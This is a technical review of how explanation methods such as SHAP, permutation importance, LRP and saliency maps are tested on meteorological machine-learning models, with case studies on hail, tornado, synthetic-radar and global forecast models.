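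Setting a network's weights by hand removes the doubt about what the network computes. In the additive benchmark, the weights could be set so that the network computed the sum exactly, and integrated gradients would then score 1. But forecasters use trained models, so a large part of what they need to know is how well an explanation method works on the imperfect functions that training produces. Krell and colleagues' 360 networks are more informative about that, even though the right explanations for them are less certain.

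For images, the 2026 framework paper describes another approach, which involves altering parts of the picture, recording how the model's prediction changes, and treating those changes as the correct importance. This ties the answer to the model, but the way the picture is altered determines in advance which methods will score well. Altering one part at a time is occlusion, so methods that resemble occlusion will score best. For min(a + b, 1) at (1, 1), altering one input at a time would give both inputs zero importance, and integrated gradients would be scored as wrong.

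Altering weather inputs one at a time can also produce impossible atmospheres, so Higgs and colleagues suggest changing coherent groups of variables together. For a storm, that might mean strengthening the whole updraft along with the moisture that feeds it. A researcher can do this in a physics-based simulation, where the equations keep the rest of the storm consistent. The learned model's response would then show how the storm's ingredients together affect its hail probability, but not how much each one contributes.

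## Disagreement and stability tests on real models

Nobody knows the right explanation for a model trained on real storms, so researchers must test explanation methods indirectly. They can apply several methods to the same model and check whether the results agree. They can also alter the model or its inputs and check whether the explanations respond as they should.

### Nine or ten rankings of the same predictors

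Flora and colleagues compared explanation methods on four models in the first of their two 2022 papers. Three of the models predict whether a storm will produce a tornado, severe hail or severe wind. Their inputs come from the Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental ensemble of US storm simulations on a 3 km grid that forecasts up to six hours ahead. Each case is the 30-minute track of a simulated storm, described by 113 predictors and labeled by whether a report of the hazard matches the track. The fourth model predicts whether a road surface will be below freezing. It uses 30 predictors, mostly from an hourly US forecast model, and was trained on two winters of roadside sensor data.

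The road model is a random forest. The storm models are logistic regressions, which multiply each predictor by a fitted coefficient, add the results and convert the total to a probability. They are an easy test because a logistic regression is far simpler to inspect than a neural network.

Flora and colleagues ranked the predictors in nine ways for each storm model and ten for the road model. The methods included SHAP, SAGE, LIME, and both backward and forward versions of single-pass and multi-pass permutation importance. In forward single-pass, every predictor except one is shuffled. They also used coefficient size for the storm models. For the road model, a random forest, they added tree interpreter and a score the forest produces during training.

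On average, two methods shared 6 of their top 10 predictors but agreed on the rank of only 2 or 3, even though Flora and colleagues counted ranks one place apart as agreement. Two random top-10 lists drawn from 113 predictors would share fewer than one on average. The road lists agreed more closely, but they were drawn from only 30 predictors, so they would share about three by chance.

For the tornado model, the methods differed even on the top predictor. Six of the eight ranked rotation in the lowest 2 km first, while backward permutation ranked the north–south wind near the ground first and the method based on effect curves ranked the length of the storm track first. Flora and colleagues considered every ranking physically plausible, and worry that a developer who runs only one method will accept whatever ranking it produces. They cite a study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues in which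 about a third of 25 participants tended to favour the explanation that better matched their intuition.

### Effect curves agree where there are plenty of cases

Unlike a ranking, an effect curve shows whether a predictor raises or lowers the forecast. It plots the model's average response across the predictor's range. The oldest version, partial dependence, sets a predictor to the same value in every case, averages the forecasts, and repeats this for other values. This creates impossible atmospheres, as shuffling does. Accumulated local effects avoids most of them by using only cases that already have nearby values. It measures how the forecast changes over each small step and adds up the changes.

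Flora and colleagues compared these curves with ones built from SHAP, LIME and, for the forest, tree interpreter. They also plotted how often the event occurred at each value. The methods agreed much better on curves than on rankings, but partial dependence differed from the others on the storm models, where it seriously underestimated some effects.

The methods gave different results where cases were scarce. For the hail model, they gave similar effects for low and moderate radar reflectivity but diverged at high values. All of them still showed that higher reflectivity makes hail more likely, though by different amounts. The strongest storms are rare, so the curves are least certain for the cases that a forecaster most needs to get right.

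### What disagreement proves

Two explanation methods may disagree because they measure different things. If they are meant to measure the same thing in the same model and still disagree, at least one of them is unsuited to measuring it.

The hail model has an example of the first kind. It had learned that higher values of one predictor, the maximum reflectivity between 3 and 5 km, make hail less likely. This relationship is the opposite of the pattern in the data, and it offsets correlated predictors, as the water vapour predictor did in the lightning model. Some methods ranked the reflectivity predictor first, and forward permutation ranked it near the bottom. Both rankings make sense, because removing the predictor from the full model removes a correction that the model needs and lowers skill, but a predictor with the wrong sign doesn't help on its own.

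The methods answer different questions, but that can't explain all their disagreement. If predictors were independent, backward single-pass permutation and the logistic regression coefficients should give the same ranking. On the real storm data, the two shared a fair number of top-10 predictors but agreed on few ranks. Flora and colleagues attribute this to correlation among the predictors. They also compared methods that measure relevance with methods that measure importance, and these disagreed about as much as the whole set did. If the difference in purpose were the main cause, they should have disagreed more.

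Agreement between single-pass and backward multi-pass on the top predictor adds no evidence, because backward multi-pass always takes its top predictor from single-pass. In *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I*, both methods ranked vertically integrated liquid, a radar estimate of the water in a column of air, first for every type of model. The consistency across model types does add evidence.

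The agreement between SAGE and forward single-pass permutation is more worrying. They agreed perfectly on the ranks of the top predictors for all three storm models, probably because both break the links between predictors. Yet when Flora and colleagues tested the rankings against skill, SAGE did worst on all four of the original models and forward single-pass was also weak. A developer who had run only these two methods would have been reassured by their agreement.

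### Checking a ranking by retraining

Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) tested importance scores against model skill in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2*. They drew 5,000 random subsets of the predictors, trained a new model on each, and measured its skill. For each ranking method, they then added up the importance scores of the predictors in each subset. If a method assigns importance well, subsets with higher totals should produce more skilful models.

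Most methods passed with the full set of predictors, and they performed similarly. About 30 of the 113 storm predictors supply most of the skill, so any method that roughly identifies those will do well. SHAP was among the best, and Flora and colleagues suspect this is because they used a variant that groups correlated predictors. The coefficients did well for the storm models, while tree interpreter and the forest's built-in score did poorly for the road model.

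According to the paper's abstract, correlated predictors made permutation methods less faithful than SHAP and similar methods. In the detailed results, however, backward single-pass permutation was one of the more faithful methods even before the developers removed any predictors, particularly on the road data. Correlation between predictors reduces faithfulness less when the predictors are also strongly related to the outcome. On the road data, the average correlation was 0.20 between predictors and 0.19 with the outcome. On the storm data, it was 0.22 between predictors but only 0.10 to 0.12 with the outcome.

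Because this test retrains the model, it measures something slightly different from faithfulness to one model. The hail model relies on reflectivity at 3 to 5 km, but a new model trained without it can adapt, so a method that correctly reports the original model's reliance would score lower. Flora and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures something between what one model uses and what any good model would need.

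A good overall score also doesn't guarantee a good list of top predictors. The researchers trained models on each method's top 15 predictors and again on its bottom 15, expecting a large gap in skill. LIME produced the largest gap for hail, and forward multi-pass produced the largest for wind. SHAP separated the two groups of wind predictors poorly, although it had been one of the best methods for wind in the main test. So a developer can't rely on one method for every hazard.

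### Fewer predictors, less disagreement

Flora and colleagues then removed the overlapping predictors. They dropped some by hand, such as storm averages that nearly repeated storm maxima, and others by fitting a logistic regression with a penalty that sets redundant predictors' coefficients to zero. This left about 30 or fewer of the 113 storm predictors and 11 of the 30 road predictors. The new models had practically the same skill as the originals.

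The ranking methods disagreed much less about the smaller models. Flora and colleagues measured how much the rank of each of the ten highest-ranked predictors varied between methods, then averaged these spreads, giving more weight to the highest-ranked predictors. The average spread fell from 30.14 to 2.82 for hail, and by a factor of two to three for the other three models. They point out that some decrease is inevitable because a shorter list has fewer possible ranks. The hail list became about four times shorter while its spread became more than ten times smaller, so the shorter list doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. For the other three models, it might account for most of the change.

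After overlapping predictors were removed, the coefficients, SHAP and backward single-pass permutation were consistently among the most faithful methods. Backward multi-pass was among the worst, which counts against the common assumption that it improves on single-pass when predictors are correlated.

They also checked whether leaving out the less faithful methods reduced the disagreement. Using only the three most faithful cut the spread to a fifth of what three methods would typically give for the original hail model, and to about two-thirds for the tornado model. It made almost no difference for wind or roads. The gains are partly circular, since methods chosen because they track the same measure of skill are likely to agree with each other.

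Removing predictors does not reveal which ones matter in the atmosphere. The original tornado model relied mainly on low-level features such as rotation near the ground. The smaller model forecast equally well but relied more on features higher in the storm, so a scientist could publish either list of features as the key ingredients for tornadoes. Among Krell's ten networks, tested on synthetic data, models with equal skill had also learned different functions.

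*Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction* (2026), a more recent example, applied one explanation method, SHAP, to four models that predict the mudslides heavy rain sets off in burned areas. Rainfall was in the top tier for all four, but the order of the other predictors differed. Boosted trees, which build each tree to correct the errors of earlier ones, used data on how easily the soil erodes, while the random forest rarely did. The study warns against treating any one model's SHAP ranking as a definitive statement of physical importance. A better explanation method would not have removed the disagreement between models, since the method was the same for all four.

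### Five criteria for a heatmap

For heatmaps, retraining on thousands of subsets is impractical, so computer scientists have proposed dozens of measures that need less computation. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied a set of them in climate science. They trained two networks to name the decade from a map of one year's average temperatures, using 40 simulations covering 1920 to 2080. The fully connected network was right on about 67 per cent of the test maps and the small image network on about 71 per cent. Their estimates of the year were typically off by about five years.

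The choice of method mattered even in this simple task. For 2068, Deep SHAP and the basic LRP rule gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic, so climate scientists reading different maps might disagree about whether the cool patch there helped the network recognise the decade.

Bommer and colleagues scored the methods on five criteria, with two measures for each.

Robustness is how little the heatmap changes when the input changes slightly. The test added weak random noise to each temperature map ten times and compared the new heatmaps with the original. One measure is the largest change in the heatmap relative to the size of the noise, and the other is the average change.

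A heatmap is faithful if the cells it gives the most credit drive the network's output. One measure replaces the top 1 per cent of cells with noisy estimates from their neighbours, then the top 2 per cent, and so on up to 50. At each step, it records how often the network still names the same decade. If the heatmap is faithful, the network changes its answer early. The other measure alters 40 random cells at a time and checks whether the change in output matches the credit given to those cells.

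Randomisation tests check whether the heatmap changes when it should. The researcher either scrambles the network's weights or asks for an explanation of a decade that the network didn't predict.

Complexity describes whether the credit is concentrated in a few cells or spread thinly over the whole map. One of the two measures uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality.

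Localisation is whether the highest-scoring cells fall inside a region that the researcher chose in advance, in this case the North Atlantic.

The raw measures run on different scales, so Bommer and colleagues converted them to skill scores, the same device that forecasters use. A perfect heatmap scores 1, and one no better than random numbers scores 0. For randomisation, the zero point is a heatmap that never changes. These are the results for the fully connected network:

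| Criterion | Skill scores | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.85 to 0.93 | no clear winner |
| Faithfulness | up to about 0.6 | input times gradient, integrated gradients, basic LRP |
| Randomisation (scrambled weights) | 0.58 to 0.99 | gradient, SmoothGrad and similar methods |
| Complexity (Gini) | up to 0.47 | attribution methods |
| Localisation | up to about 0.33 | positive-only LRP |

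No method did best on every test. Attribution methods were more faithful, while sensitivity methods responded more to scrambled weights. Bommer and colleagues note that much of the difference in faithfulness comes from how faithfulness is defined, because the measures evaluate contributions rather than sensitivity.

Some results changed with the network. For the image network, robustness varied widely between methods. Positive-only LRP went from the best localisation score to the second worst. The composite LRP rule, which had done best in the test with circles and squares, was the most robust method but less faithful than the other attribution methods. One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier test favoured smooth maps, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different networks and tasks.

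The criteria shouldn't count equally. Only faithfulness and randomisation test the heatmap against the network. Robustness is desirable only if the network itself is steady. If a storm model's probability jumps from 20 to 70 per cent after a tiny change in moisture, the model has a fault, and a faithful heatmap should change sharply too. Complexity mostly measures how easy the map is to read, and localisation measures plausibility. Bommer and colleagues chose the North Atlantic for the localisation test partly because Zachary Labe and Elizabeth Barnes had earlier identified it using LRP, so the comparison may favour LRP slightly. Every method scored poorly, so Bommer and colleagues suspect that their region was the wrong size or in the wrong place.

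They recommend that researchers decide which criteria matter for their task, score several methods on them, and use the scores to choose. For their own network, they would choose basic LRP and add a sensitivity method such as SmoothGrad to show what LRP misses. This is sensible for a climate scientist who can spend weeks on the analysis, but hard to apply to a hazard model that its developers retrain regularly, since the scores can change with the network. The 2024 survey *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* lists standard evaluation benchmarks among the field's remaining needs.

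The scores also don't show whether heatmaps can help anyone spot a bad forecast. Bommer and colleagues mainly explained correct predictions. When they included incorrect ones, the scores were similar, so a method seems to work about as well when the network is wrong. But a forecaster would need the heatmaps themselves to look different in those cases, which the scores don't measure.

### Scrambling the weights

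Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced the weight-randomisation test in 2018. It compares the heatmaps of a trained network and a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing about the weather. If the two look the same, the trained network's heatmap can't be showing what that network learned. It might just be tracing the edges of the storm in the input. A meteorologist could easily find such a map convincing, because she would look at the edges of storms too.

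Bommer and colleagues scrambled the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and correlated each new heatmap with the original. The average correlation should be low. Their skill scores of 0.58 to 0.99 correspond roughly to correlations between 0.42 and 0.01, so every method's heatmaps changed to some degree. Positive-only LRP did worst on both randomisation measures and also gave cells the wrong sign in the synthetic tests, which together are good reasons to avoid it.

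However, a lower score doesn't always mean that a heatmap is wrong. Suppose a linear model multiplies three inputs, 10, 1 and 0.1, by weights of 1, 2 and 3. The contributions are 10, 2 and 0.3. If the weights change to 3, 2 and 1, the contributions become 30, 2 and 0.1. The two gradients have a correlation of −1, so the gradient passes the test easily. The two sets of contributions have a correlation above 0.99, so input times gradient seems to fail, yet each set is exactly right for its model. The first input dominates both sets because it is so large, and no ordinary change in the weights will alter that.

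On a temperature map, a region with a very large anomaly could likewise receive most of the credit for many different networks. This probably explains some of the gap between attribution and sensitivity methods. It also means the test is best for rejecting methods whose maps hardly change, and poor for ranking the others.

Passing doesn't prove much either. A method that assigned credit at random, using the weights as a seed, would give a completely different map whenever the weights changed and pass perfectly.

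### Models readable by design

Another response to disagreement is to build models that people can read directly instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for this in 2018, arguing that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black boxes with separate explanations. A post hoc explanation has to simplify, so it will sometimes be wrong about the model, and the user won't know when. With a readable model, the calculation itself explains the forecast, so there are no separate explanations to disagree.

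A prototype network applies this idea to images. During training, it learns a small set of typical patterns, called prototypes, each tied to a piece of a real training image. To make a forecast, it compares parts of the new image with each prototype, multiplies the similarities by weights, and adds the results. In a made-up hail model, a storm might have a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype with a weight of 3 and 0.5 to one with a weight of −1, for a score of 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2. A forecaster could look at the earlier storms the two prototypes came from and see how much each one counted. This is closer to how forecasters already work, since they recall similar storms when they judge the guidance.

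The sum is exact, so two explanation methods cannot disagree about it. But the network still calculates the similarities in its hidden layers. It may match two storms because they share a radar artefact, while the forecaster assumes it matched them by shape. She still needs a heatmap to check.

Simpler models have a similar weakness, even when every coefficient is visible. The storm models in Flora and colleagues' study have one coefficient for each of their 113 predictors, which makes them about as readable as models of that size can be, but the hail model still had the wrong sign for reflectivity. Several measures of reflectivity rise together in a real storm, so anyone reading that coefficient alone would misunderstand how the model responds.

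How much skill a simpler model loses depends on the problem. Flora and colleagues removed most of the predictors from their storm models with almost no loss of skill, and they argue that developers should accept a complex model only if the gain in skill makes a practical difference. But those models use predictors that meteorologists had already designed, so the results provide little evidence of how much skill a prototype network would lose on raw radar or satellite images. In the synthetic ocean benchmark, a linear regression did far worse than a neural network. A global model that forecasts the whole atmosphere has no obvious interpretable substitute.

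Flora and colleagues also reject the claim that simplification is a defect. They argue that an explanation as detailed as the model would be just as hard to understand, and that meteorologists routinely use conceptual models of storms in place of the full equations of motion. This is fair, but meteorologists rely on those conceptual models because they have been compared with real weather for decades. A heatmap or a SHAP chart needs the same kind of checking against the model it describes, and most users won't have done it.

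O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, suggest that climate researchers should supplement post hoc methods by learning from how modellers came to understand physics-based climate models. Those models are also too complicated to read line by line, but they consist of separate parts, so when a model produces too little cloud over the ocean, its developers can test the cloud scheme on its own. Learned models could be built in parts too, for example with one component that estimates updraft strength and another that turns it into a chance of hail. A developer could then check the updraft estimate against radar without an attribution method.

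## Case studies that compare explanations with meteorological knowledge

In most published work on explaining hazard models, researchers train a model, run an explanation method on some of its predictions, and check whether the result agrees with what meteorologists know about the hazard. If it does, they usually conclude that the model has learned something physically sensible and that forecasters have some reason to trust it.

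In 2019, David John Gagne and colleagues compared a neural network's explanations with the current understanding of how hail grows. They trained an image network on simulated storms from an ensemble to predict whether a storm would produce hail larger than 25 mm within an hour. They then used permutation importance and feature optimisation, which adjusts an input image until the network responds as strongly as possible. The network responded to large lapse rates and to wind shear that favours wide updrafts, both of which fit that understanding. However, the forecast model had also calculated the hail size from its own equations, so the network was learning physical relationships already built into the simulation. This made a match with hail physics more likely than it would be for a network trained on reports of real hail.

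Ryan Lagerquist, Amy McGovern and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a storm would produce a tornado in the next hour, using a radar image of the storm and a vertical profile of the nearby air. The networks did well on strongly rotating supercells, where the textbook signs of a tornado are clearest. *Making the black box more transparent* applied saliency maps, Grad-CAM and optimised inputs to tornado, hail and winter precipitation models. It presented these methods as a toolbox for meteorologists rather than testing whether the maps were faithful.

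### Synthetic radar from satellite images

The most thorough of these case studies, *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller, 2020), concerns GREMLIN, a network that estimates radar echoes from satellite data so that forecast models can use them where radar coverage is poor. GREMLIN takes three infrared channels and a map of lightning and estimates the strongest radar echo above each point on a 3 km grid. The team trained it on 1,798 scenes from April to June 2019 and checked it on 448 scenes, mostly from July. Its estimates explained about 74 per cent of the variance in the observed echoes.

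Hilburn and colleagues started by removing abilities from the network and retraining it, rather than with a heatmap. One version looked at each pixel separately, so it couldn't use the surrounding cloud pattern. With only the main infrared channel, this version detected no strong echoes in an example scene. Letting it use the surrounding pixels raised the probability of detection from 0 to 0.24, and adding lightning more than doubled that. Over all the validation scenes, the typical error for the strongest echoes was as large as 25 dBZ (the unit of radar reflectivity) without cloud patterns or lightning and 12 dBZ with both. So the network needed both, though these experiments couldn't show how it combined them.

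Hilburn and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to GREMLIN. For an output pixel near lightning, the heatmaps placed most of the relevance where lightning was present, in the infrared channels as well as in the lightning channel. The researchers then set all the lightning in the scene to zero and made the heatmaps again. The relevance moved to places where the infrared temperature changed sharply, mainly cloud edges. They concluded that GREMLIN uses lightning when there is some nearby and cloud edges when there isn't.

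Part of this result was inevitable because LRP assigns no credit to an input of zero. The lightning channel is zero wherever there is no lightning, so its heatmap could only highlight lightning. The infrared results are more informative because the method did not force credit in those channels to follow the lightning. Another reason for caution is that the GREMLIN heatmaps in *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* (Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn, 2020) use the positive-only version of LRP. That version later performed poorly on synthetic data and when researchers randomized a network's weights.

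Hilburn and colleagues supported the conclusion about cloud edges with artificial storms as well as heatmaps. They built each storm from two smooth shapes, a broad one for the anvil (the spreading cloud at the top of a thunderstorm) and a small one for the overshooting top, where a strong updraft pushes through the anvil. They varied the shapes' size, position and sharpness over thousands of settings. Sharper edges produced stronger estimated echoes, and the arrangements that produced weak echoes tended to look physically unrealistic. They took this as a sign that the network had learned what real storms look like, but noted that a cleverly built counterexample might still fool it.

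Feature optimisation found such counterexamples. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn report that when they let the software change the input freely to get the strongest echo, it always produced adversarial examples, meaning patterns that drive the output up without looking like weather. The first search could return only storm-like shapes because it had no others to choose from, so the two results are consistent. GREMLIN responds sensibly to storms but also responds strongly to some things that aren't storms. Reporting only the first search would have made the network's behaviour look more consistent with meteorology than it is.

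Saliency maps gave a third result. They were almost identical for every scene that Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn tried, and they showed that the easiest way to raise the estimate was to add lightning nearby. This probably describes the network's sensitivity correctly, but saliency maps alone would not have revealed that the network uses cloud edges. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn also warn that heatmap software for image-to-image networks can produce a meaningless map, without any error message, when the user hasn't chosen an output pixel. The map will still have bright areas, and a meteorologist could probably find a plausible reason for some of them.

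### Random forests for next-day severe weather

In *Comparing and Interpreting Differently Designed Random Forests* (2022), Loken, Clark and McGovern studied how random forests turn an ensemble of ten detailed storm simulations into next-day probabilities of hail, severe wind and tornadoes. They used 653 days of forecasts and 34 kinds of predictor, which they sorted into storm variables (such as updraft strength), environment variables (such as instability), indices that combine several ingredients, and latitude and longitude. They then calculated each predictor's contribution with tree interpreter, which credits a predictor with the changes in probability at the splits that use it along a case's path through the trees.

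The top predictors made physical sense. For hail, they were the rotation of the simulated updraft between 2 and 5 km and an index that forecasters designed for large hail. For tornadoes, the top predictor was rotation in the lowest 3 km, which earlier research had also found to be the better guide. The way the predictors combined was sensible too. A modest amount of rotation lowered the hail probability when the hail index was near zero and raised it when the index was near 2. A simulated storm may be weak or in the wrong place, so it is reasonable for a forest to give some weight to a favourable environment around it.

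Loken and colleagues also trained forests on subsets of the predictors. Forests that used only storm variables and indices did about as well as forests that used all the predictors, and slightly better for tornadoes. Yet tree interpreter attributed a substantial share of the predicted probabilities to the environment variables, which changed the probability more than any other group when a tornado was reported. For hail, they raised the probability on average even at points where no hail was reported. Loken and colleagues call this mismatch between importance and skill counterintuitive, since one would expect the most important variables to be the most skilful. They suggest that the forests used environment variables often partly because there were more of them.

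Latitude and longitude show the same effect. One type of forest had one copy of each coordinate, and the other had a copy from each of nine neighbouring grid points. The forest with nine copies relied on location much more, especially for wind. On 23–24 May 2020, location lowered that forest's wind probabilities over the Great Plains and raised them in the eastern United States. Loken and colleagues think this probably reflects biases in the wind reports rather than the weather.

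### Does a forest learn the ingredients?

Forecasters traditionally assess the risk of severe storms by checking for moisture, instability, lift and wind shear, an approach called ingredients-based forecasting. *Can Ingredients-Based Forecasting Be Learned?*, a previously published study included in Mazurek's *Insights from Machine Learning-Based Forecasts of Convective Hazards and Environments* (2025), examines whether the Colorado State random forests use these ingredients. The study used tree interpreter to split each forecast at each location in 2021 and 2022 into 6,615 contributions, one for each combination of 15 variables, 49 grid points and nine times of day.

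*Ingredients-Based Explainability*, a 2024 conference abstract by Mazurek, Hill and colleagues, reports patterns "largely consistent" with what one would expect. Instability, wind shear and forecast rainfall usually raised the probabilities most. The height of the cloud base mattered more for tornadoes than for hail or wind, as observations suggest it should. Heat and moisture variables dominated in summer, and wind variables had more influence in the cooler months. Conditions in the late afternoon and evening, when most severe storms occur, received most of the attribution.

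Mazurek considers the time-of-day result remarkable because the forests don't receive the hour as a predictor. But each variable enters as separate columns for fixed times, so a forest can learn that instability at 21 UTC is more useful than instability at 12 UTC. It still had to learn this from daily reports with no times attached, and it could have learned something else.

Some results didn't match meteorological knowledge. Tornadoes depend strongly on wind shear in the lowest kilometre, and hail more on shear through a deep layer, but the forests used the shallower of two shear variables more for hail and the deeper one more for tornadoes. Mazurek offers several possible explanations, including flaws in the training, gaps in what meteorologists know, and the way the variables are defined. The shear layers end at fixed pressures, so they are thinner over high ground, and the shallow one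 nearly vanishes over parts of the High Plains. She says these explanations are speculative without further analysis. She also found that convective inhibition, the resistance of the air to rising, strongly lowered the probabilities in parts of the Southeast and Ohio Valley, and it is unclear why.

In another mismatch, the credit for hail over the Great Plains peaked between about 03 and 06 UTC, after the peak in hail reports. The forests might be wrong, but Mazurek notes that people report less hail after dark and that radar estimates put the true peak slightly later in some places, so the forests could be closer to the truth than the reports. However, the same reports are the evidence for the agreement in other places.

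The study covers every forecast day in the two years apart from a few with missing data, so the researchers couldn't have picked only favourable days. However, most of the analysis leaves out places where the forecast probability was below 5 per cent for hail and wind or 2 per cent for tornadoes. It therefore describes how the forests forecast severe weather but provides little information about the storms they missed.

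### Finding faults

An explanation that looks wrong can be very useful to a developer if it leads to a better model. The GREMLIN study, the study by Loken and colleagues, and the study of the Colorado State forests all found something odd, but none reports that an explanation led the developers to change the model. The closest example in severe weather is the unit errors that Flora and colleagues found with SHAP charts, but those errors were in the input data, not the models.

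GREMLIN's developers did find a fault and fix it, but ordinary verification revealed it. Strong echoes are rare, so a network trained on plain mean-squared error concentrated on the common weak ones and badly underestimated the strong ones. Hilburn and colleagues noticed this on a standard diagram of hits and false alarms. They then changed the error measure so that each pixel's squared error had a weight of

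w = exp(b × yᶜ)

where y is the observed echo, scaled so that 60 dBZ equals 1. They trained 45 networks with different values of b and c and chose b = 5 and c = 4. With those values, an error at 60 dBZ counts about 148 times as much as one where there is no echo, while an error at 30 dBZ counts only about 1.4 times as much. The estimates of strong echoes improved greatly with little loss for weak ones. Hilburn and colleagues also sorted the errors by the height of the sun and found that daytime estimates had the most room for improvement, so they recommended adding the satellite's daylight channels.

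Explanations can reveal faults that verification misses because the faults also affect the test data. In the best-known case, from 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to show that a photo classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse pictures. Its test scores looked fine because the test pictures had the tag too. The heatmap only raised the suspicion, which the researchers confirmed by removing the tag from horse pictures and pasting it onto pictures of other things.

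The wind reports could be a fault of this kind. Mazurek points out that the Colorado State forests frequently give wind probabilities in the Mid-Atlantic, where a dense population and many trees lead to many estimated gusts, even though instruments measure severe gusts most often on the Great Plains. Loken's latitude and longitude results are consistent with this. Verification wouldn't reveal the problem, because the developers score the forests against the same reports. A corrected forest could even score worse while forecasting real wind better. To find out, the developers would need to score both versions against measured gusts alone, which are fewer and also have gaps.

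### Why agreement is weak evidence

Agreement with meteorological knowledge shows only that an explanation is plausible. Such agreement is easy to get because meteorologists choose predictors they already know matter, so almost any ranking will have something sensible at the top. For example, Flora and colleagues found nine conflicting rankings for each storm model and considered all of them physically plausible.

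A plausible explanation is strong evidence that a model is sound only if faulty models rarely produce one. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of hazard models are sound, and that 90 per cent of sound models and 70 per cent of faulty ones give plausible explanations. Of every 100 models, 72 would be sound and 14 faulty among those with plausible explanations. A developer who sees a plausible explanation should then be about 84 per cent confident (72/86) that her model is sound, only slightly more than the 80 per cent she started with. If a harder test still passed 90 per cent of sound models but only 20 per cent of faulty ones, passing it would raise her confidence to about 95 per cent. None of the case studies estimates how many faulty models would pass its test.

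Confirmation bias also affects how researchers interpret results. A mismatch can mean that the model is wrong, that the explanation is wrong, or that the meteorology is incomplete. The usual study design gives no way to tell which, so researchers decide afterwards. When optimised inputs for GREMLIN looked nothing like storms, Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn suspected that the method suits classification better than image translation. When instability ranked low for hail, Loken and colleagues speculated that the hail index already contained the same information. When the Colorado State forests placed hail later in the night than the reports did, Mazurek raised the possibility that the reports were wrong. These suggestions are reasonable, and some are probably right, but a study can't count against the model if researchers treat matches as evidence for it and explain mismatches away.

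Picking cases by hand adds to the problem, because a clear success makes the best illustration. Mazurek's example is a tornado forecast for 29 November 2022 that was better than a forecast based on the long-term average and covered nearly all of the reports. The contributions from instability, shear and rotation look sensible, but they might have looked just as sensible on a day when no storms formed.

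In another chapter, Mazurek sorted the Colorado State forecasts by weather pattern and compared the most skilful quarter with the least skilful. The best forecasts tended to occur with strong large-scale forcing and many storm reports, but at times the best and worst forecasts came from very similar conditions. For hail, the same pattern was the most common in both groups. If the ingredients are similar for good and bad forecasts, explanations that list them may be similar too, and wouldn't help a forecaster decide which forecast to doubt. Mazurek didn't compare the contributions between the two groups, and left the link between contributions and skill for future work.

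### Predictions made in advance

The simplest remedy is to write down, before computing an explanation, what it should show and what would count as a failure. For the Colorado State random forests, a meteorologist might have predicted that deep shear would contribute more than shallow shear to hail probabilities, that the reverse would hold for tornadoes, and that cloud-base height would matter most for tornadoes. The first two predictions would have failed and the third would have succeeded. Reporting those results is more informative than calling the explanations "largely consistent" with meteorological knowledge, because readers can see how many predictions failed and how risky each one was.

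Even with predictions made in advance, researchers need to change something and see whether a mismatch goes away to find its cause, as Hilburn and colleagues did when they removed the lightning. For the shear puzzle, researchers could define both layers by height above the ground and retrain the forests. If deep shear then became more important for hail, the variable's definition caused the mismatch. If nothing changed, they could train new forests with different random samples and try a second explanation method, to check whether the pattern comes from one particular forest or from tree interpreter.

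The most direct test of plausibility would use a model with a known fault. A researcher could train one random forest to predict hail from the real reports and another from reports with most of the night-time hail deleted, then explain the same random sample of hits, misses and false alarms from both. Meteorologists who don't know which forest is which would say which explanations look wrong. If they pick out the faulty forest no more often than chance, their approval of an explanation is very weak evidence that a model is sound. Their approval would be some evidence if they identify the faulty forest reliably, at least for faults of that kind.

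Some of this would take little work, because the data for *Can Ingredients-Based Forecasting Be Learned?* are public and include the contributions for 727 days alongside the forecasts and the storm reports. Anyone could state in advance how the contributions should differ between hits and false alarms, and then check whether they do.

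## Sensitivity and internal-feature studies of global forecast models

Global models are harder to explain than hazard models because they have no single output. GraphCast, for example, forecasts millions of numbers at every six-hour step. Some researchers calculate how a chosen part of the forecast depends on the starting conditions. Others examine the numbers inside the model and try to match them with weather phenomena meteorologists recognise, such as hurricanes.

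### Gradients and adjoint models

Suppose a forecast shows a violent storm reaching France in 36 hours. A small error in today's moisture estimate near the Azores might greatly change the storm's strength, while the same error over Siberia would make no difference. Meteorologists have long used adjoint models to map this sensitivity. They choose one number from the forecast, K, such as the average wind energy over the Bay of Biscay, and the adjoint gives ∂K/∂X, the change in K per unit change in each starting value X. This takes one backward run, whereas changing the starting values one at a time would take millions of forecasts.

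An adjoint is laborious to write. Its developers have to replace the physical model with a straight-line approximation around one forecast, including awkward processes such as the formation of rain, and the approximation usually breaks down after a few days. A learned model doesn't need this work, because the software that trained it already calculates gradients. A 36-hour forecast consists of six steps of six hours, and the chain rule multiplies their effects:

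∂K/∂X₀ = ∂K/∂X₆ × ∂X₆/∂X₅ × ... × ∂X₁/∂X₀

Here X₀ is the starting state and X₆ is the state after six steps. If each step multiplied a small moisture excess by 1.5, the excess would be about 11 times as large after 36 hours.

The result is a saliency map, so it shows what would change the forecast rather than what produced it. Higgs (2026) describes saliency in machine learning and adjoint sensitivity in meteorology as closely related.

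### Cyclone Xynthia

*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) examines the sensitivities of SFNO, a learned global model, for the storm Xynthia, which struck western Europe in February 2010. For reference, the researchers used sensitivity maps of the storm that James Doyle and colleagues had already made with the adjoint of a physical model. They ran SFNO for 36 hours from midday on 26 February, then calculated the gradient of the average wind energy over the Bay of Biscay with respect to all the starting fields. The gradient calculation took minutes on an ordinary processor.

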